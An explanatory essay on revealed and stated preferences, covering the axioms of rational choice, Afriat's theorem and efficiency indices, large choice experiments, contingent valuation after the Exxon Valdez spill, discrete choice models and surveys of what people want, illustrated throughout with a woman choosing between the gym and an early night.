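# Revealed and stated preferences, and whether human desire is one ranking or a vector that changes with context

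## Preferences, rankings and the two ways of finding them out

A preference is an attitude or disposition in favour of one option over another. Economists, psychologists and philosophers study preferences because much of what they try to explain or judge, from the price of bread to whether a policy leaves people better off, depends on what people want. Researchers cannot observe preferences directly, so they have to infer them. A revealed preference is inferred from what a person chooses among the options open to her, and a stated preference from what she says in a survey, in answer to a hypothetical choice or in an instruction.

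Stated and revealed preferences often differ. A woman may say that she wants to exercise, but go to bed early on Monday and go to the gym on Thursday. She may arrange to see friends every evening one week, then turn down their invitations and stay at home the next. It is hard to tell from what she says and does what she wants.

That is two questions. The first is about evidence. Should an observer believe what she said or what she did, and if what she did, on which day? The second is about the structure of her preferences. She may have a single ranking of all the evenings she might spend, and Monday may have differed from Thursday in some way that a careful description would show. Or she may have several separate desires, for rest, fitness, company and quiet, whose importance changes from day to day. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, though people easily confuse them. An economist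 who trusts only choices and a survey researcher who takes people at their word could each conclude that people have one ranking or several desires.

### What a ranking requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody. Saying that the woman prefers the gym to an early night is different from saying that the gym would be better for her. It is comparative because it sets one thing against another. "She likes the gym" doesn't express a preference, because it doesn't specify what she would give up to go there.

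Suppose a person has three ways to spend a free evening: the gym, dinner with friends, or an early night. The basic relation between any two of them is "at least as good as", in her own judgment. If the gym is at least as good as dinner, but dinner is not at least as good as the gym, she strictly prefers the gym. If each is at least as good as the other, she is indifferent between them. Her comparisons form a ranking if they meet two conditions.

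Completeness requires that, for any two options, she finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. With three options, she needs a verdict on all three pairs, even if that verdict is indifference. This is a demanding condition, because people can choose without meeting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who must pick one of five objects and knows which she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Someone who sees her leave for the gym learns, at most, that she ranked the gym first, and learns nothing about how she compares dinner with bed. She may have no verdict on some pairs, not even indifference, in which case her preferences are incomplete.

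Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If she puts the gym above dinner and dinner above an early night, she must put the gym above an early night. Comparing three options in pairs, with each verdict being better, worse or equal, allows 27 patterns of answers, and only 13 of them are transitive.

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers and equally good options get the same number. With a finite list of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Each option's number can then be the count of options it is at least as good as, including itself, so the gym gets 3, dinner 2 and the early night 1. Both conditions are necessary. If she preferred the gym to dinner, dinner to bed and bed to the gym, the gym's number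 would have to be higher than itself. If she had no verdict on dinner against bed, no two numbers could represent that, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Moscati (2005), in *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971*, recounts that Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen showed in 1954 that some rankings of infinitely many options have no utility function, and that Gérard Debreu in the same year specified conditions under which one exists.

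Transitivity, one of these conditions, has well-known counterexamples. In one, a drinker is offered a row of a thousand cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, and each of the others has one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the thousandth.

An example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Schumm bears more closely on the idea that people want several things at once. Three boxes of Christmas ornaments each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. The chooser prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison she finds the other two colours equally attractive. Her preferences therefore form a circle. This doesn't show that judging things on several components breaks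 the ranking, because her preferences are already inconsistent within each colour. She finds the red balls in boxes 2 and 3 equally attractive, and those in boxes 3 and 1 equally attractive, yet she prefers the one in box 1 to the one in box 2. This is the coffee problem again, within a single colour. If she ranked the balls of each colour consistently, this particular circle could not arise, but others could, depending on how she combined the colours. For example, choosing whichever box won on more colours could produce a circle, much as majority voting can among voters who are each consistent.

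The best-known argument that a rational person should avoid circular preferences is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents to swap any stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument works only if she will always pay for the next swap, however much she has already paid, and a collector who notices what is happening can stop. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued instead that nobody would know what "preferred to" meant if preferences were circular, just as nobody would know what "longer than" meant if lengths were. Both arguments concern what preferences ought to be like or what the word should mean, so neither is evidence that real people's preferences are transitive.

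### How much the numbers mean

Squaring the woman's utility numbers turns 3, 2, 1 into 9, 4, 1, which keeps the order the same. If utility is ordinal, only the order matters, so both sets of numbers (or 100, 2, 1) describe her equally well. If utility is cardinal, the sizes of the differences matter too. With the original numbers, moving from an early night to dinner is worth as much to her as moving from dinner to the gym. With the squared numbers, the first move is worth 3 and the second is worth 5.

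As long as she chooses between evenings that she is sure to get, nothing she does can show which set of numbers is right. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, illustrated this with the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, which fit anyone's behaviour equally well.

The two sets of numbers predict different behaviour once risk is involved. Suppose a friend offers her either dinner for certain or a coin toss that sends her to the gym on heads and to bed on tails, and she judges a gamble by its average utility. On the first set of numbers, the toss averages 2, the same as dinner, so she is indifferent. On the second, it averages 5 against dinner's 4, so she takes the toss. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, developed formal methods for putting preferences on a scale of this sort, where differences are meaningful but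 the zero and the unit are conventional, as they are for temperature. They took preferences as basic and constructed the numbers to fit them, rather than returning to the measurement of pleasure.

The distinction matters for anyone who thinks a person has several desires, because a ranking can't show that rest counts twice as much as fitness this evening.

### From pleasure to choice

The founders of modern demand theory in the 1870s and 1880s started from pleasure, and took preferring something to mean getting more pleasure from it. *The road not taken* (Bruni and Sugden, 2007) describes the mainstream economics of that period as based on theoretical and experimental psychology. Francis Edgeworth held that utility was directly measurable and imagined an instrument to measure it, the "hedonimeter", as *Retrospectives* (Colander, 2007) recounts. William Stanley Jevons admitted that utility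 could not be measured, Moscati notes, but still wrote it as a mathematical function. He also added up the utilities of different goods as if the value of one never depended on how much a person had of another. In 1892 Irving Fisher tried to extract a measure of utility from people's economic choices and found that his method worked only on that same assumption. Vilfredo Pareto then stopped trying to measure utility and kept only the order of preferences. He argued that people's observable behaviour is enough to construct a scale of preferences, but not enough to single out one utility function from the many that fit the scale. Hicks and Allen thought that probably none of his contributions was more important. In 1934 they rebuilt demand theory around how much of one good would just compensate a person for losing a little of another, a quantity that does not require measurable utility. Paul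 Samuelson thought that even this kept traces of the old psychology, and in 1938 he proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice, with no reference to states of mind.

The usual account, in which the young Samuelson led a steady removal of psychology from economics, is too simple. Moscati (2019) finds in *Not a behaviorist* that Samuelson himself advocated ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938, so his image as a committed behaviourist is misleading. Most economists did not adopt the radical proposal either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view that preferences are mental orderings now appears to dominate in both economics and psychology, though philosophers still argue about what economists mean by "preference".

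The difference between treating preference as a state of mind and treating it as a pattern of choice mattered less in the theory of demand than one might expect. According to Moscati, economists had shown by 1950 that starting from an ordinal ranking and starting from consistent choices put the same restrictions on what a consumer buys. The difference does matter when people say one thing and do another. The woman who praises exercise but went to bed on Monday can have chosen against her preference only if preference is a state of mind rather than a pattern of choice.

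### Three kinds of context

Context is whatever changes a choice besides the option itself. The word covers three rather different things.

The most familiar kind of context is the person's own state. A woman who slept badly on Sunday wants to go to bed on Monday, but by Thursday she has caught up on sleep and wants to go to the gym. A person's state also includes her purposes. Whether she prefers a load of wood or a load of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a house or build one.

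The menu is the set of options on offer. Suppose a woman is choosing between the gym and an early night, and is inclined towards the early night. A friend then suggests a ten-mile run in the rain. She has no intention of going on the run, but the gym looks easy by comparison, so she goes to the gym, even though only the menu has changed. This should not happen if she chooses by one fixed ranking, because adding a worse option does not change which of the original options ranks highest.

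How a question is asked can also change the answer. A woman who says yes to "Do you want to be fitter?" may well say no a minute later to "Will you give up an hour's sleep for the gym tonight?" Psychologists have found many such effects, including framing, where describing the same options differently changes what people pick, and preference reversals, where people choose one item but put a higher price on the other. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, observes that economists now generally accept such findings as facts to be explained, although many expect to explain them within the standard theory.

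Tiredness, the wording of a question and the menu of options challenge the idea of a stable preference to different degrees. Tiredness seems like a good reason to want something else, and an hour at the gym on no sleep is arguably a different thing from an hour there after a good night. The wording of a question doesn't seem like a reason at all. The menu is harder to classify, since a new option sometimes gives the chooser information about the old ones and sometimes merely distracts her.

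### The views and their disputes

On the revealed-preference view, people's choices show what they want. *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands, 2014) describes revealed preference as a broad programme containing several different theories. Researchers who use stated preferences hold that people can be asked what they want, and that their answers reveal wants that no available choice would. Others hold that a person has several desires at once and that their weights change with circumstances, so Monday's choice shows only what counted most on Monday. Another view is that people often have no settled preference until someone asks them to choose, and form one as they answer.

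People who hold these views disagree about whether one ranking can account for every change of context if the options are described finely enough, and about whether to believe the woman's words or her choices when the two conflict. They disagree about how much a machine could learn about her values by watching her, since her actions also reflect habit, fatigue and mistakes. Finally, they disagree about what objective a designer should give a machine meant to serve her, when she wants one thing on Monday and another on Thursday.

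## The view that choices show what people want

The case for trusting choices starts with the fact that observers can check them. If a woman goes to the gym on Thursday and pays for a class, other people can see that she went, but not how much she wanted to go. If she tells a survey that she loves exercise, she gives up nothing by saying so, and she may be flattering herself or trying to please the interviewer. To go to the gym, she has to spend money and give up an early night. People do occasionally join gyms to impress others, but that is more expensive than saying they love exercise.

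An economist who relies on choices needs no theory of what goes on in a buyer's head. To predict how many exercise classes a woman will buy when the price goes up, he needs a record of how many she bought at various prices. His forecast is the same whether she goes for her health, her looks or the company. This was much of the appeal of the 1938 proposal by Paul Samuelson, who thought that utility was a weak foundation for a science because it could not be measured. In 1948 he recast the theory of consumption in terms of "revealed preference", the name still used today.

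The term "revealed preference" now covers several ideas, which Beck (2024) separates in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. As a research programme, it is a set of methods for inferring a utility function from people's choices and using it to predict other choices. As a claim about evidence, it holds that economists should consider only choices. As a claim about what preferences are, it holds that "she prefers the gym to bed" just means that she would choose the gym when both are available. An economist can accept this last claim for her technical use of the word and still be describing her state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine.

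If preference is defined as choice, "she went to the gym because she preferred it" becomes "she went to the gym because she went to the gym", which explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes the wrong view of explanation. She argues that a theory can explain by unifying many separate facts under one pattern, without naming the cause of each. This seems fair as a defence of economics, which mostly deals with large numbers of choices, but it is less help to someone who wants to know why this woman went to bed on Monday.

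### "Mindless" economics

The best-known defence of the claim about evidence is Gul and Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), which argues against economists who wanted to test economic models with findings from psychology and neuroscience. In passages that the economics blog Noahpinion (2015) quotes, they point out that economic data come in the form of choices. They say a doctor can't find out how averse to risk a patient is by examining her body, because only her choices can reveal it. If a new theory based on brain scans or interviews predicts different choices from the old one, they argue, economists can test it by looking at choices, and if it doesn't, it makes no difference to economics.

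The dilemma is a good argument, but it shows only that choices can test a theory after people have made the relevant choices. Beck discusses the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of a person who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, to stay calm. An economist who has watched her only on ordinary days will give her a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function fits every choice the economist has seen, but its prediction will be wrong the first time she has an important meeting. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the evidence against the function will itself be a choice, but the economist could have learned about the tea in advance by asking her about meetings.

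*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) defends the view that preferences are patterns of choice. According to Beck, Thoma sees three advantages in treating the mind as a black box. Economics stays clearly separate from psychology, it doesn't depend on doubtful theories of mental processes, and it applies to any agent whose choices are consistent, however the agent arrives at them. Beck replies that economics can keep all three advantages while treating preferences as mental states. It can define a preference as whatever inner state combines with beliefs to produce choices, without saying how the brain does this. If he is right, the advantages come from ignoring psychological detail and give no reason to think that preferences are patterns of choice.

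### What consistent choice requires

The claim that people choose what they want most would be empty if any behaviour could count as showing what a person wants most. Revealed preference theory avoids this by specifying which patterns of choice no single ranking could produce.

The weak axiom of revealed preference applies to two choices at a time. If someone chooses A when she could have had B, she must not choose B on another occasion when she could have had A. A person might choose the gym over dinner, dinner over an early night, and an early night over the gym, when each evening offers only two of the three. Her choices form a cycle, but they don't break the weak axiom because no pair comes up twice.

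The generalised axiom closes the gap by covering chains of choices. It applies to purchases, where the options are baskets of goods that a shopper can or cannot afford. If she buys basket A when B costs no more, her choice directly reveals that A is at least as good as B. If she likewise reveals that B is at least as good as C, then A is indirectly revealed to be at least as good as C, and the same holds for longer chains. Under the axiom, if a chain leads from A to C, A must have cost at least as much as C on the day she bought C. If A had been cheaper that day, she could have had something at least as good as C, with money left to keep or spend on more of what she likes. The axiom allows ties, so a shopper who is indifferent between two baskets can buy one this week and the other next week at the same price.

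Suppose the woman spends £100 a month on gym classes and dinners with friends. In March, a class costs £20 and a dinner £10, and she buys four classes and two dinners. In April, a class costs £10 and a dinner £20, and she buys two classes and four dinners.

| Basket | Cost in March | Cost in April |
|---|---|---|
| 4 classes, 2 dinners (bought in March) | 10 | 8 |
| 2 classes, 4 dinners (bought in April) | 8 | 10 |

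In each month she could have bought the other month's basket and had 2 left over. Her March choice therefore reveals that she prefers the March basket, and her April choice reveals the opposite. Her choices break both axioms, and no ranking on which more is better could have produced them.

### What Afriat's theorem establishes

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a utility function fits a finite list of prices and purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy the generalised axiom. To fit, the function must give bigger baskets higher numbers, and must give each basket the shopper bought at least as high a number as any other basket she could have afforded at the time. Without the first condition, a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any purchases.

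Afriat also showed how to build the function. His method looks for a number for each basket she bought and a positive weight for each month, which one can think of as the value to her of a little extra money that month. For any two purchases i and j, the numbers u and weights w must satisfy

u(i) − u(j) ≤ w(j) × (cost of i at j's prices − cost of j at j's prices).

In the example, the March basket would have cost 2 less than the April basket in April, so its number must be lower than the April basket's by at least 2 times April's weight. Likewise, the April basket's number must be lower than the March basket's by at least 2 times March's weight. Each number would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible.

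If she instead buys 6 classes and 2 dinners in April, also for 10, the contradiction disappears, because this basket would have cost 14 at March prices and she couldn't have afforded it then. If both weights are 1 and the March basket gets the number 0, Afriat's conditions allow any number from 2 to 4 for the April basket. If it gets 3, one function that fits both purchases gives each basket the lower of two numbers, its cost at March prices minus 10 and its cost at April prices minus 7. Nothing she could afford in March scores above 0, and nothing she could afford in April scores above 3, which are the scores of the baskets she bought.

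The choice of 3 was arbitrary, though, and it affects the ranking. If the April basket gets 2.5, the same construction ranks 2 classes and 8 dinners above 7 classes and 1 dinner. If it gets 3.5, the order is reversed. Both functions fit all her purchases so far, so the theorem shows that she has behaved as if she were maximising some utility function, but not which one. More purchases at other prices would narrow the range of possible functions, provided her preferences stayed the same.

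The theorem doesn't show that anything like the function exists in her mind either. A shopper who found the prices confusing and always bought equal numbers of classes and dinners to avoid thinking about them would meet the theorem's conditions. So would a person who consistently bought things that made her miserable. Economists who use the theorem know this, and many want only a compact description of past purchases that they can use to predict new ones. Judging what would be good for a shopper from her purchases requires many more assumptions.

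### How inconsistent is inconsistent?

A person either satisfies the generalised axiom or doesn't, and one careless purchase is enough to fail. In the early 1970s Afriat proposed a measure of how badly someone fails, which economists call the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, they shrink every budget by the same proportion, so that fewer of the baskets the person turned down count as affordable, until the contradictions disappear. The index is the largest fraction of each budget that can be kept without a contradiction.

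In the original example, each month's budget is 10 and the other month's basket costs 8. Cutting each budget to 90 percent leaves her 9, which is still more than the other basket costs, so the contradiction remains. Cutting it to 80 percent leaves her 8, exactly what the other basket costs. The two baskets then count as tied, which the axiom allows, so her index is 0.8.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index in terms of wasted money, because a shopper whose choices are not fully consistent spends more than necessary to reach the levels of utility she is aiming for. If the woman considers the two baskets equally good, then in each month she paid 10 when she could have bought the other basket for 8, and so wasted a fifth of her money.

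That interpretation assumes that she wanted the same things in both months. Perhaps she was training for a race in March, and in April an old friend came to stay. In that case she bought classes when she needed them and dinners when she had someone to eat with, both at bad prices, and wasted nothing. The prices and purchases are the same under either interpretation, so the index is too. An economist could remove the contradiction by counting a class during training as a different good from an ordinary class, but he couldn't tell from the purchases alone that he should.

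A score also means little unless we know how hard the test was. Suppose someone picks a random point on each month's budget line, with fractions of classes and dinners allowed. Their choices contradict each other only if the March basket was affordable in April and the April basket was affordable in March. Each happens a third of the time, so both happen one time in nine. This person therefore passes the test eight times in nine without having any preferences, and their average index is about 0.98.

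### Tests on large samples

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a much harder test on 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant saw 25 randomly drawn budget lines and on each one divided points between two accounts, where points in one were usually cheaper than in the other. The computer would pay out only one account, with an equal chance of either, so putting everything in the cheaper account gave the best average return, and putting equal points in both removed the risk. At the end the computer picked one of the 25 rounds and paid the participant a quarter of a euro for each point earned in it.

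Twenty-five lines make 300 pairs, though not all of them cross. Somebody clicking at random would almost certainly contradict themselves in at least one crossing pair or longer chain, which is why Choi and colleagues consider the test powerful.

The average index was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12 percent on average to remove the contradictions. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though they faced 50 budget lines, which gave them more chances to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch participants, those with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below those with high incomes, and older participants scored 5.1 points below younger ones. The gaps for education and sex were about half as large as the gap for age.

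Choi and colleagues treat the index as a measure of how well people make decisions, and they compared it with wealth. Among households of similar income, education and composition, a score one standard deviation higher for the person who managed the household's finances was associated with 15 to 19 percent more wealth. The version published in 2014 reports the same range. Controlling for past income hardly changed the result. The association is striking for a game about points, but the main analysis includes only about 500 households, and it can't show that consistency makes people richer.

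Consistent choices can also be poor ones. Someone who puts every point in the first account, whatever the prices, gets a perfect index of 1, although she will often be buying the more expensive points for no reason, since the two accounts are equally likely to pay. To detect this, the researchers combined each person's 25 choices with a copy in which the accounts were swapped. Anyone who treats the accounts as interchangeable should be just as consistent on the combined set. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Only 29 people put nearly everything in one account throughout, so most of the drop came from people who made the mistake some of the time.

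People who choose consistently in one setting may not do so in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared people's supermarket purchases, taken from scanner data, with their choices in experiments. Consistency at the supermarket did not correlate with consistency in the experiments' risky choices. Consistency correlated moderately between experimental tasks, and its correlations across product types and periods within the supermarket were low to moderate. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be several skills rather than one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Dutch experiment measured a general ability, although the link with wealth still needs some explanation.

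Supermarket records also differ from experiments in a way that matters more for the woman and her evenings. Over months of shopping, people have guests, fall ill, and start and abandon diets, whereas an experimenter tries to keep everything except prices constant. Choi and colleagues note that if some unobserved factor affects what a person wants, her choices will still pass the test as long as that factor stays fixed, but may fail if it changes. High scores in an experiment therefore show that people choose fairly consistently while their circumstances stay the same. They provide very little evidence about whether one ranking would cover both Monday and Thursday. Low scores don't settle that question either, because misclicks and arithmetic mistakes also lower the index.

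### Choosing on a false belief

Philosophers most often object that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues that people choose among the options they think they have, so we can't infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. *Objects of revealed preference* gives the example of a man who prefers apples to bananas but takes a banana because he thinks the apple is made of wax. If preference is just choice, he prefers bananas, yet he would take an apple he could smell. Similarly, if the woman went to bed early on Monday because she thought the gym was closed, her choice doesn't show how she ranks sleep and exercise.

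Thoma answers that economists should describe the options as the chooser sees them. On this approach, the man chose a banana over a wax apple, and the woman chose bed over a walk to a locked door. The description of the options then depends on beliefs, but a preference is still only a pattern of choice among them. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism and argues that it leaves the main motives for revealed preference theory intact. According to Beck, Thoma sets two conditions. The description must agree with what the chooser believes about her options and their consequences, and it must include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it was present rather than absent.

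This does deal with the wax apple, but it weakens the original appeal of choices, which was that anyone can observe them. Suppose two women go to bed on Monday, one because she prefers sleep and the other because she thinks the gym is closed. On Thoma's account they have made different choices, but nobody could tell by watching them.

Beck also argues that the economist is using information about the woman's preferences, under another name, to describe her options. The description is supposed to include only the features that would change what she chooses, and the natural explanation is that those are the features she cares about. Thoma could respond that her condition mentions only choices and beliefs, so it requires only further facts about what the woman would choose. Beck replies that the difference would then be one of terminology, because both descriptions require the same investigation.

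Another way out is to treat every option as a gamble. *Objects of revealed preference* points out that talk of belief is too crude anyway, since the man may only suspect that the apple is wax. In the statistician Leonard Savage's approach, taking the apple is a gamble that yields an apple if it is real and a lump of wax if it isn't, and probabilities represent the man's doubts. If a real apple is worth 10 to him, a banana 6 and wax nothing, he takes the apple when he thinks the chance that it is real is above 60 percent, and the banana when he thinks it is below.

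An observer who sees a man choose a banana over an apple once can't tell whether he doubts the apple is real or dislikes apples. Further choices can separate the two. If he would rather bet on the apple being real than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize, he thinks the apple is more likely real than not. This is the best reply for someone who wants to rely on choices alone, because it infers both beliefs and preferences from behaviour. However, it needs many well-designed bets, and somebody still has to decide what each bet is about. Since the apple may be wax, the man's other option is something like "the thing that looks like an apple", which describes how the fruit appears to him.

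Hausman also discusses outcomes that nobody gets to choose. A voter chooses how to vote but not who wins, and her preference about who wins explains her vote. A defender of revealed preference can reply that she would choose this candidate if the decision were hers, but that predicts what she would do if she believed she had the choice. It is not an observation of behaviour, and it attributes to her now a disposition that depends on a belief. Economists can often ignore these difficulties because shoppers usually know what is in the packet. But someone observing the woman on a single evening may have no series of bets and no second Monday to compare, so he will probably have to ask her whether she thought the gym was closed.

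## The view that people can be asked what they want

An observer who has to ask the woman whether she thought the gym was closed could also ask her what she wanted to do that evening. Researchers who study stated preferences rely on questions like this because people make few choices that show how much they value some things. Nobody can buy a clean coastline or an honest court, for example, and people have limited control over their health. A written instruction to an AI agent is also a stated preference.

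Even when people do choose, they choose from what they can afford and know about. Hawkins (2025), in *Stating the revealed preferences of choice*, gives the example of North American cities where nearly all the available homes are detached houses. A family living in one might have preferred a flat, but its choice can't show this if nobody built any flats. Hawkins therefore rejects the common assumption that revealed preferences are the "Gold Standard", though he admits that people can say anything they like in a survey.

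A question can also isolate one trade-off. An evening at the gym differs from an early night in exercise, company, sleep and cost, so the woman's choice doesn't show which of these mattered to her. A researcher can ask her to suppose that the class is free, that her friends are away and that she would lose exactly one hour of sleep, then change one of these conditions and ask again.

Most of these researchers ask people to choose, so they have more in common with Samuelson than one might expect. They disagree with his followers mainly about whether a choice with nothing at stake is good evidence.

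### Contingent valuation and the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Local fishermen could add up their losses, but many Americans who would never visit Alaska also cared about the damage, and their purchases didn't show how much. The state of Alaska hired Richard Carson and colleagues to estimate this loss by contingent valuation, in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something if they could buy it.

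Interviewers described the spill to 1,043 people across the country and told them that another like it would probably happen within ten years unless ships escorted tankers through the Sound. Each household would pay for the escorts through a one-off tax. The interviewers then asked each person whether they would vote for the programme at one of four prices, $10, $30, $60 or $120, which the researchers had assigned at random. They then repeated the question with a higher price if the person had said yes, or a lower one if the person had said no.

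In the first vote, about two-thirds of respondents accepted $10 and about a third accepted $120. The researchers used both votes to estimate how quickly support fell as the price rose, and found that half of households would pay at least $31. Multiplying $31 by about 91 million households gave $2.8 billion. The researchers considered this estimate conservative, partly because the median does not reflect how much the most willing households would pay. No court ruled on the estimate, because Exxon had settled the governments' civil claims for $900 million in 1991.

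Exxon paid for research into the weaknesses of contingent valuation. In the best-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people what they would pay to cover oil ponds that were killing migratory birds. The average offers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Economists call it insensitivity to scope when people will pay about the same however much of a good they get. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, both economists, argued in 1994 that people who answer such questions are mostly expressing approval of a good cause. Defenders of the method replied that the questionnaire had described even 200,000 birds as only about 2 percent of the population, so respondents could reasonably have thought that all three losses were small.

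The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which was writing the US rules for such damage claims, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether contingent valuation was reliable. In 1993 the panel concluded that it could be reliable enough to give courts a starting point, but set strict conditions. Researchers should interview people in person, ask for a yes-or-no vote, remind respondents what else they could do with the money, and check that their answers depend on the scope of the damage.

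When Desvousges and two colleagues reviewed 109 studies in 2012, a little over a third passed that check, about 15 percent failed and the rest gave mixed results. Passing only requires people to offer detectably more for a larger amount, so with enough respondents, offers of $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000 would pass.

Diamond and Hausman proposed a harder test, which checks whether the answers add up. Suppose the woman would pay £10 a week for one gym class and, having paid for it, another £6 for a second. She should then be willing to pay £16 for the two together. If she instead says £10 for the first, £10 for the second and £12 for both, no single ranking fits her answers. This test is better than asking only whether she would pay more for two classes than for one, because it specifies how much more.

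### Discrete choice experiments

Contingent valuation puts one price on a whole package. In a discrete choice experiment, researchers divide the package into features, usually including price, and repeatedly ask people to choose among hypothetical options that combine those features in different ways.

Suppose the woman chooses between a dozen pairs of evenings, which differ in whether she exercises, whether she sees friends, how long she sleeps and what she pays. The researchers assume that each evening has a utility made up of a weighted sum of these features, V, and a random term for everything they left out. Under a standard assumption about how the random terms vary, the probability that she chooses evening i is

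P(i) = exp(V(i)) / [exp(V(1)) + exp(V(2)) + …],

where the sum runs over all the evenings on offer. This is the logit formula. A computer then searches for the weights, or coefficients, that make her actual answers most probable.

Suppose the coefficients are 0.9 for exercise, 0.6 for friends, 0.7 for each hour of sleep and −0.1 for each pound she spends.

| Evening | Exercise | Friends | Sleep | Cost | V |
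|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym class with friends | yes | yes | 7 hours | £5 | 0.9 + 0.6 + 4.9 − 0.5 = 5.9 |
| Early night | no | no | 8 hours | nothing | 5.6 |

The gym is ahead by 0.3, so the formula gives it a probability of 57 percent. If the class cost £10, the gym would be behind by 0.2 and its probability would fall to 45 percent.

Her willingness to pay for a feature is its coefficient divided by the coefficient on price, ignoring the minus sign. An hour of sleep is worth 0.7 / 0.1, or £7, because spending £7 lowers V by as much as an hour of sleep raises it. By the same calculation, the company of friends is worth £6. These ratios are easier to interpret than the coefficients, whose size also depends on how random her answers are. If all the coefficients doubled, she would choose the gym 65 percent of the time instead of 57, but an hour of sleep would still be worth £7.

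The formula rules out some effects of context by assumption. In the table, she is 1.35 times as likely to choose the gym as the early night, and this ratio stays the same whatever other evenings the researchers add. Adding a ten-mile run in the rain to her options could never make her more likely to choose the gym, although such effects seem to happen. More elaborate models relax this assumption, and many allow the coefficients to differ between people. But an hour of sleep will have the same coefficient on Monday as on Thursday unless the researchers record how tired she is and let the coefficient depend on it.

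### Asking people how their lives are going

Well-being surveys are simpler, because respondents rate their own lives. The Global Flourishing Study follows more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and one territory. According to Harvard Gazette's *The things that money can't buy* (2026), people in richer countries tend to rate their lives as a whole and their finances more highly than people in middle-income countries, but they report worse relationships and less meaning. Anyone comparing how well countries are doing overall has to decide how much each of these counts.

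Some surveys ask people directly how much things matter to them. UCL's *Health more important than wealth for generation X in midlife* describes research in which about 8,000 British people born in 1970 rated parts of life from 1 to 10. Health averaged 9.3, friendships 8.9 and having money 6.1. But people could rate everything a 9 because they didn't have to choose between things, so we can't tell from these scores how much money anyone would give up for a friend.

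It is also unclear what people are rating. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues asked survey respondents what they had in mind when they answered questions about happiness and life satisfaction. The respondents' accounts differed from researchers' assumptions about which parts of life, what period and whose interests such answers cover.

### Over a million hypothetical choices

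In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each respondent rated aspects of life over the past year from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes in those ratings. Someone who had rated her sleep at 58 and her freedom from loneliness at 70 might choose between raising the first by 4 points and the second by 5. The changes ranged from 1 to 8 points, and about half the questions concerned losses instead of gains.

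Respondents had to assume that nothing else in their lives would change, which is hard to imagine for something like pollution, which also affects other people. The instructions in Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues' *Web Appendix for "What Do People Want?"* (2026) therefore describe two copies of the Earth, identical except for the one change. Respondents had to pick one for themselves and their loved ones to live on, knowing that both planets would continue to exist and that nobody already there would be affected.

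The researchers used the answers to estimate the marginal utility of each aspect, meaning how much one more point of it is worth. Suppose a point of sleep is worth 3 to the woman and a point of company is worth 2. She would choose 4 points of sleep (worth 12) over 5 points of company (worth 10), but she would choose 7 points of company (worth 14) over the sleep. By varying the sizes of the changes, researchers can find the ratio at which people switch from one option to the other.

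Real answers are less tidy, so the model also allows for error. The probability that she chooses the 4 points of sleep over the 5 points of company is

Φ(ln(12 / 10) / σ),

where σ measures how erratic her answers are and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If σ is 1, she chooses sleep 57 percent of the time. If σ is 0.2, she chooses it 82 percent of the time. The researchers estimated a separate σ for each person, so that consistent respondents counted for more, and they let marginal utilities differ from person to person around an average for each aspect.

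Benjamin and colleagues collected over a million choices from 3,358 people, but their estimates for 126 aspects use 574,282 choices by the 896 people who answered questions about all of them. In their revised abstract, they mention only this smaller group.

Family, money and health ranked highest. Among parents, a point of "Your children's health" was worth about 67 points of an average aspect. Other aspects near the top were mostly worth 5 to 20 times the average, while life satisfaction, which many surveys treat as a summary of well-being, was worth only about twice the average. Status ranked near the bottom, along with generosity and trust in the courts. The researchers also used a computer to group aspects with similar descriptions. Aspects about love and relationships averaged 3.6 and those about sleep averaged 1.04, so for the typical respondent a point of the first was worth about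 three and a half points of the second.

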